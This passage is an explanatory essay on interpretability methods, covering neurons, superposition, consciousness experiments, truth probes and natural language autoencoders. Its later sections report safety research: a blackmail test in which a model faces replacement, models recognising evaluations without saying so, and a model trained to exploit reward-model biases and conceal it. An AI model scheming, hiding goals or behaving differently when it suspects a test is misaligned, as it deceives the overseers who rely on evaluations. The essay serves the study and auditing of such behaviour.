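In a two-dimensional stream, $w$ might be (0, 1), and the average Jacobian might turn it into (0.5, 1). If the rows of $U$ for "John" and "Mary" are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), their scores are 1.1 and −0.2. A positive activation then favours "John", and a negative one favours "Mary". In the real neuron the signs are reversed, so negative activations favour "John".

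The average can be misleading because some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*. Their improved version computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster of similar activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. The lens also expresses everything as tokens, so it could fail to show what a neuron does if the neuron mainly affects where a later attention head attends.

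With the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because it concerns what a neuron writes on a given occasion. The "John" neuron counts as contributing a single concept, although it responds to both a hacking tool and a Gospel. Knowing that it writes "John" may be enough for changing the model's output, but using it to detect discussions of the Bible will produce false alarms.

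Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They describe this as an approximately fixed basis, meaning that a direction has much the same effect at different depths. This doesn't imply that the stream's individual coordinates are meaningful. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the memory was distributed and still readable.

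The sequel, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful without any extra training or labelled data. An AI agent or a simple search chose neurons for a given purpose based on the text that activated them, their descriptions and their J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did better at steering, in which an experimenter adds a neuron's output vector to the stream to change the model's behaviour, and roughly matched trained methods. We would expect this difference if a neuron's output is easier to interpret than the range of inputs that activate it.

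Researchers can also compare the same neuron before and after further training, without training a new dictionary. Shone and Dunlap report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. They also examined methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide it instead of removing it.

### What counts as one job?

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent estimate depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two. Mistakes in the tools also affect the estimate. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

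Recursive generalization makes the judgement harder. In an illustration from 高, a neuron that responds to yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but enough steps can connect almost anything, so the explanation is hard to refute unless researchers track how the neuron's responses change during training, as Cammarata has begun to do. Even a correct account of how broccoli came to activate the neuron doesn't help anyone tell from its activation whether the picture shows broccoli or flowers.

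A firmer standard is how the rest of the network uses a neuron. If later layers respond in the same way to "diy" and "do it yourself", it makes sense to say the neuron has one job. If some later units combine it with evidence of flowers and others with evidence of vegetables, it has at least two jobs, even if it acquired them naturally. The modes Tigges and colleagues identified come close to this standard because they depend partly on which units use the neuron's output. Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B is less firmly grounded, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it.

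### Weak activations and rare inputs

Most of the good results concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are more precise in those ranges. Weaker activations tend to reflect looser associations, such as steam engines for the *Titanic* neuron.

This pattern doesn't rule out superposition in the neurons, since many neurons in the toy models of superposition would have shown it too.

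A small rise in average loss also doesn't show that weak activations are unimportant. Suppose they matter for one token in 10,000, and removing them raises the loss on that token by 5. An average loss of 2 would then rise by 0.0005, or 0.025 per cent. A rare but dangerous behaviour could disappear from the simplified model without visibly changing its average loss.

Results also depend on the texts researchers use. The apparent meaning of BERT's coordinates, for example, changed from one dataset to the next. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that a major reason for interpreting language models is to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and suggests testing Goodfire's methods on nonsense text, system prompts, tokens that cause strange behaviour, attempts to get round safety rules and patterns that a model has to learn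 from the prompt. Writing new text that strongly activates a neuron is a step towards such tests, but that text is based on the neuron's description, so it is unlikely to reveal a function the description omits.

### Crowding in the residual stream

A model can have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer working near its full capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs compression much more because it carries the output of every layer.

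Linsefors also argues that superposition in both the stream and the neurons would create too much interference. A neuron reading from a stream in superposition already receives a slightly wrong value for the feature it needs. If the neurons were in superposition too, each would add errors of its own, and Linsefors doubts that correcting them would be worth the extra machinery. As further evidence, Linsefors cites VPD, a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into subcomponents. It found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

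Toy models give mixed support. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compute absolute values, and its neurons became polysemantic. But the features reached those neurons without the interference that Linsefors thinks makes such sharing impractical in a transformer. Another toy model seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs through a noisy residual stream, and the advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

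Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still take neurons in language models to be polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on context. They also describe a problem that would remain even if every unit were perfectly readable. If one neuron writes along (0.6, 0.8) and a later neuron reads along (1, 0), the connection between them has a strength of 0.6, even if the two are never active on the same text. Many such connections in a crowded stream are accidental, so researchers can't work out a circuit from the weights between labelled neurons alone and have to check which connections matter on real inputs.

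Attention is another gap, because the 2026 studies of neurons concern MLP layers, and attention heads have no equivalent hidden units with a nonlinearity applied to each one. RelP holds the attention pattern fixed when it estimates a neuron's effect. Like the early attribution graphs, it can therefore trace what information a head moved but not why it attended to a particular position.

### A lower level or a better description?

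Moving from latents back to neurons is a return to a lower level in the sense that the architecture supplies the units. But a level of description also includes a choice of which differences to mention, and this choice has changed since researchers first sorted images by how strongly they activated a neuron. The new descriptions are mainly better descriptions of the same units. They separate positive from negative activations, give less weight to weak ones, and include what the neuron writes and which circuits use it.

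Neurons are also more like sparse autoencoder features than they appear. Each neuron writes along one fixed direction in the residual stream, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 112 neurons for each of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. Together they form a large dictionary of overlapping directions, and the network computes their activations exactly. Later layers may still respond to combinations of these directions, so single neurons may not be the best units for describing the information those layers use.

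Single neurons are too small a unit for many questions. Arora and colleagues needed a set of neurons to describe how Llama infers a city's state. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, a researcher would still have to find that set and intervene on it to show that the model works out the state before naming that state's capital.

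## Can a system's states be read without its own report?

Researchers could test the claim about Dallas because they already knew that the city is in Texas. They have no independent answer to many other questions, such as whether a model takes a conversation to be a safety test. Researchers usually settle such questions about people by asking them.

In an experiment, a person's own report can serve as a label for their brain activity. Suppose volunteers in a scanner say "face" on some trials and "house" on others. A researcher can train a classifier on half of the trials and check its predictions against the volunteers' answers on the other half. Without the answers, the researcher could still sort the brain activity into two groups, but would not know which group went with seeing a face.

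Labels matter for testing as well as for training. Fink (2024), in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, points out that any two variables correlate to some degree in a finite set of data. A claim that some brain activity goes with an experience is therefore testable only if it also covers new cases, and testing it requires knowing whether the experience occurred in them.

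### A principle adopted before the experiment

No instrument measures experience directly, so experimenters need a rule for inferring it from something they can observe. Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, calls such a rule a pre-experimental bridging principle. The most common one is that people are conscious of what they say they are conscious of. It doesn't cover animals, so some experimenters train monkeys to press a bar to show what they see. Chalmers thinks that a broader principle lies behind both practices. On this principle, information is conscious if it is directly available for controlling many kinds of behaviour, including speech. He calls this global availability, and sets out the search for the neural basis of consciousness as an argument:

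1. Consciousness goes with global availability (the bridging principle).
2. Global availability goes with some neural process N (the experimental finding).
3. Therefore, consciousness goes with N.

Experiments can support only the second step. The first has to come from reflection on what counts as conscious and from people's acquaintance with their own experience. This limits how the conclusion can be used. If N is a 40-hertz rhythm, a popular candidate in the 1990s, finding that rhythm in a test tube would not show that the test tube was conscious, because the rhythm mattered only as a sign of global availability. Chalmers adds that several answers can be right at once, since a rhythm at one level of description may be part of a shared workspace at another.

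Researchers can test for representation without a report more easily than they can test for consciousness, because they can change an internal state and see whether the system acts as if the content had changed. The Othello network produced no description of its board, yet changing its activations changed its moves in the expected way. The researchers still relied on the bridging principle that a state represents a black tile if it carries information about black tiles and guides moves accordingly, and they would have needed such a principle at any level of description.

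### Eye movements instead of answers

Reporting an experience also produces brain activity that researchers may mistake for the basis of the experience, because the person must attend to the experience, judge it, remember the judgement and prepare a response. Neuroscientists therefore developed no-report experiments, many of which use binocular rivalry. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different image, but people usually perceive only one at a time, and their perception switches every few seconds although the images stay the same.

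Nikos Logothetis and colleagues had already studied rivalry in monkeys. They found that about 80 per cent of neurons in V1 responded steadily throughout, while about 90 per cent of those in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area, followed the switches in perception (Kozuch and Kok, 2026, *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience*). But the monkeys had to press bars to report what they saw.

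With moving images, an experimenter can do without the bars and infer the perceived direction from eye movements alone. The eyes follow a drifting pattern slowly, jump back, and follow it again, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. In *Perceptual Rivalry*, eight observers viewed stripes drifting left with one eye and right with the other. During the slow phase, their eyes moved left at an average of 1.15 degrees per second when they perceived leftward motion, and right at an average of 1.09 degrees per second when they perceived rightward motion.

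In 2014, Frässle and colleagues used this reflex to compare people who reported each switch with people who only watched. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* reports that the frontal activity linked to rivalry almost disappeared during passive viewing. The researchers concluded that this activity came from reporting or introspection and did not drive the switches.

Recordings from individual electrodes gave a different result. In *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022) studied two monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw. They examined 364 units, each a neuron or a small cluster of neurons, that preferred one direction of motion. During spontaneous switches in perception, 277 of these fired more on average when the monkey's eyes indicated that it perceived the preferred direction,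 and the difference was statistically significant for 147. The researchers could also decode the perceived direction from many units together. They suggest that brain scanners may be too coarse to pick up such activity, so the disagreement may be partly about the level of description. The question isn't settled, since Smith (2026), in *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, still concludes that frontal activity is more closely related to task demands and introspection.

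Removing the report can also change what subjects think about. In *The No-Report Paradigm*, Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022) argue that people with nothing to do start to daydream, so the drop in frontal activity may reflect lost interest in the stripes. The philosopher Ned Block has the opposite worry, which he calls the "bored monkey" problem. With so little to do, subjects may think about what they are seeing even though nobody asks them to. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* accepts that no-report experiments exclude only outward reports, not private judgements.

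The experiments also depend on earlier reports. Kapoor and colleagues' monkeys never reported what they saw, but researchers infer it from their eye movements because such movements matched what people and trained monkeys reported in other studies. Reports also revealed where the method fails. *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry* notes that if one eye sees horizontal motion and the other vertical, the eyes move in the average direction while people perceive only one of the two. No-report experiments therefore still need reports to calibrate the measure. The calibrated measure is useful where reporting would interfere, but applying it to new images or new species requires assuming that the calibration still holds.

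Reports are imperfect labels too. Fahrenfort and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, found that penalties such as losing money changed how clear an experience had to be before people rated it as clear. Sandberg and Overgaard (2025) reply in *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'* that researchers have known about such limits for decades and still find reports useful.

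### Looking for truth without labels

Language models readily report on themselves, but they learned to do so partly from text in which people describe their own minds. A fluent account of a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning took place. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chalmers regards the chain of thought as a possible form of self-interpretation, already in sentences, but cites 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which it often gave false reasons for a model's answer. A chain of thought can also leave out important steps.

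Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model takes to be true without relying on its output or on any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, they gave the model one text with the answer "yes" and another with the answer "no", and recorded its activations for both. They removed the average difference between the "yes" texts and the "no" texts, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "yes". They then trained a probe to assign each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "yes" and $p^-$ for "no", by minimising the average of

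$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and 0.01 if they are 0.9 and 0.2. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. It is 0.04 for 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.25 if both are 0.5.

Even a perfect probe of this kind doesn't establish which end of its direction means "true", because a probe that gives 1 to every true answer and 0 to every false one has the same loss of zero as a probe that does the reverse. Someone still has to work out which end is which, and the simplest way is to check a few questions with known answers.

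Negating a statement also changes properties other than truth, such as whether most people believe it. A probe for popular opinion could therefore get a loss of zero while being wrong about every common misconception. A probe for what a character in the text believes could likewise get a loss of zero without tracking truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raise similar objections. The latter explains that the method removes the most prominent difference between the two texts and then treats the next most prominent one as knowledge.

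*Cluster-norm* proposes grouping similar pairs of texts and normalising each group separately, to remove other prominent properties before the search for a truth direction. This can reduce false leads, but the loss still has no term that favours truth over popular opinion. Any truth direction must be consistent, but a researcher needs further evidence to show that a consistent direction represents truth.

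### Turning activations into text

A truth probe can only answer questions that researchers think to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that produces an open-ended description instead. The team, mostly at Anthropic, used two language models with the same architecture as the model under study:

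1. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector in place of one token of its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector.

If the original vector is $h$ and the text is $z$, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. For example, if the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.5, 0.7), the error is 0.02. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't learn in the same way, because its choice of words involves random sampling. It therefore learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that lead to accurate reconstructions.

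This method is a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the latents. The researchers measured its success by the fraction of variance it explained, which reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require the text to be readable, so the two models could in principle invent a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given passages that stopped partway and asked what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at that point to predict the next words. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persisted through the later training. The researchers therefore chose the level of description when they wrote the instructions for the summaries,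 rather than discovering it from the activations, and the reconstruction loss then selected among descriptions of that kind.

Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so there was little sign that the descriptions contained a hidden code.

### True themes and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks where they already knew something the activations should encode. Performance improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The results show that the descriptions contain real information. They don't show that researchers need this method to get it, because a language model that could read the original text would probably also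 do well on these tasks.

The descriptions also contained many false claims, and the number stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description referred to a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Most false claims were still related to the passage. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

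Researchers can make these comparisons because they have the passage. They have no such text for checking a claim that a model is planning or suspects something, so the team looked for support from other methods.

| What the model did | What the descriptions suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Replied in Russian to a prompt in English | It represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied | The team found training examples with prompts translated into English but replies left in another language |
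| Gave the right answer, 491, after a rigged calculator returned 492 | It had worked out 491 before using the calculator | An attribution graph showed latents for "ends in 91" that outweighed one for "ends in 92" |
| Gave an even number when asked for an odd one | It represented even numbers as rewarded, as a hidden instruction implied | Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the activation to match, made odd answers much more common |

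The third check is an intervention. The researchers passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two vectors, and added it to the model's activations at one token. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it could not have worked simply by promoting a word from the new description. However, the model's behaviour in this example was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. In a similar experiment on rhyming, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description changed the rhyme only about half the time.

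### Signs of a test that the model never mentioned

Models may behave better when they recognise a test, which makes the test less informative. Researchers usually notice this recognition only if the model mentions it. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and researchers see whether it blackmails the engineer. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to do so and didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

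Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model check the 50 descriptions for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any description contained one. Two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output.

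No one can check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect that belief. Their measure of the belief was higher in evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted that direction. When they made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same for all 11, though several of the changes could have been due to chance.

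These manipulations serve the same purpose as the reports used to calibrate eye movements. They too rely on a bridging principle, that whatever makes a situation look more like a test should make the model more likely to represent it as one. The principle is reasonable, and the agreement among three manipulations is good evidence that the measure tracks something relevant, though it may not be a belief. The examples counted as awareness include a reference to a "GPQA-style question", GPQA being a well-known set of science questions. A model could recognise that style without taking the conversation to be a test.

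The researchers say that the measure works only for comparisons, so a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being tested. In the blackmail evaluation, the measure detected awareness less often than the model's own output showed it, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

### Is the text a measurement or another report?

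Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. This makes it sound like a measuring instrument, and it does share some features with one. The verbalizer receives a single vector and not the conversation, so it is less able to infer a plausible story from the context. Its training rewards descriptions from which another model can rebuild the vector, and gives no reward for making the model under study look good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think a verbalizer might describe an activation honestly even if the original model would be dishonest about it.

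In other ways, the text resembles testimony. The verbalizer is a language model that can add its own inferences. Researchers can't trace a phrase to the part of the vector that produced it, although they can do this for a latent. The loss scores a description as a whole, so false details can remain alongside true ones. A score of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, and Lampinen and colleagues' experiments suggest this remainder could include properties important to the network's computation.

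One experiment shows how hard it is to tell these sources apart. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed biases in the systems that score models during training. They then trained the model to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover this behavior. Agents with access to the activation descriptions, some of which named the Oxford study, could succeed without seeing any of the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

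But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the study. It might have drawn the study's name from its own weights, prompted by something vaguer in the activation. The activation clearly contributed something, because the relevant mentions were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn, and a verbalizer trained on a later layer did not produce them. Information from either source could help an auditor find a hidden goal, but only information from the activation supports a claim about what the activation represents.

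The descriptions are therefore more like reports than instrument readings, but they come from a second system and can be partly checked in a way that ordinary reports can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses about a model, then testing those hypotheses by intervention. The method takes too much compute to apply everywhere because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes.

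### Asking the activation, or asking the model

Researchers can also train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer specific questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Its training examples pair activations with questions whose answers researchers know from the original text, so unlike a natural language autoencoder, it needs labels. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that oracles trained on a varied set of tasks generalised to unfamiliar situations and matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests.

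Researchers can label only what they can already identify, which limits what such training can teach. An oracle can also guess an answer from the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 per cent in either direction. When asked about a response concerning electronic locks, one oracle confidently invented an explanation about a memorable brand name. These oracles learned from one narrow set of questions, so the results are less informative about the more varied training that Karvonen and colleagues used. Even so, if a researcher asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, a "yes" is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention of Russian.

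The most direct approach is to ask the model itself, but it is hard to know whether its answer is right. In introspection experiments, researchers address this by creating the state themselves. They add a direction for a known concept to the model's activations, ask the model what it notices, and compare its answer with the concept they added. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an October 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found evidence that models can introspect on their internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models can sometimes report what the experimenters added.

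Adding a direction for "bread" might also just make a model more likely to talk about bread. An answer is better evidence of introspection if the model indicates that something unusual is present before it writes any word connected with bread. Even then, correctly reporting an added concept doesn't show that a model's reports about its ordinary states are correct. A model may also be entirely unable to report some states, such as a hidden trigger for some behaviour, even though other methods can detect the trigger.

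In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. This readiness is close to what Chalmers called availability for report in 1998. The J-lens could help researchers separate what a model represents from what it could report, but any conclusion about consciousness would still need the bridging principle.

### From features to beliefs and goals

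Chalmers's 2025 proposal describes what the result should look like if all these methods worked. He wants interpretability researchers to describe systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The long-term aim is a "thought log" of a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning the game, then a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then a goal of making that move.

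The proposal builds on a 1974 thought experiment in which the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how to get from those facts to Karl's beliefs and desires and the meanings of his words. Collecting all those facts about a person is impractical, but researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about an artificial network, including its weights, activations and training history. To avoid arguments about whether such systems have minds, Chalmers uses "goal" and "belief" in a thin sense in which even a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees.

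Deriving a log from those facts would require principles about content, and Chalmers finds two main kinds in the philosophical literature. Information principles assign content to a state based on what normally causes it, and use principles assign content based on what the state causes. Information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. Use principles handle abstract ideas better but often leave several interpretations open. Many philosophers therefore combine the two, much as interpretability researchers combine probes with interventions.

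To produce a thought log, neuron-level and feature-level methods would need, among other things, to join concepts into propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made a start in 2024, using one probe for names, another for countries and a third to identify which name goes with which country, so the output can be "Greg lives in Italy". McCoy and colleagues' products of words and roles could also do this. Both methods depend on categories that researchers choose in advance, but a thought log would have to include propositions nobody had anticipated.

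The log would also have to cover inactive beliefs. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers places such standing beliefs in a network's weights and active judgements in its activations, so even a perfect description of every activation would miss most of what a network believes. A complete list is impossible in any case, because anyone who believes one thing arguably believes endless trivial consequences of it. Researchers would have to record only the most important attitudes or search for particular ones.

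Some of what a system represents may depend on things outside it. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the oceans looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. People there could be internally just like us and still mean something different by "water". If the same is true of language models, then even a complete record of a model's internal states doesn't determine everything the model represents, and researchers would also need facts about its surroundings. Chalmers instead proposes describing only the part of the content that depends on internal states, using phrases such as "the clear liquid around here".

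The hardest part of a description to add may be the attitude, such as whether the model believes something or has it as a goal. Current methods mostly find concepts, and sometimes beliefs, but have no established way to distinguish either from a goal. Labels can hide this problem. A latent labeled "sycophancy" may be active whenever a model flatters its user, but the model could tend to flatter without having a concept of flattery, let alone the goal of flattering. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain words such as "thinking" and "suspects", which make them read like a record of the model's thoughts, but the verbalizer may have learned those words from the summaries it was first trained on.

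Use principles suggest how to test for an attitude. Suppose a robot's network seems to represent "the door is locked". If that is a belief, a robot that wants to leave should look for a key. If it is a goal, the robot should lock the door whenever it finds it open. Researchers could set this internal state both when the robot wants to leave and when it finds the door open, and see which behaviour follows. This would test the state's role in a pattern of action, which neither the inputs that activate a neuron nor the words it promotes can reveal on their own.
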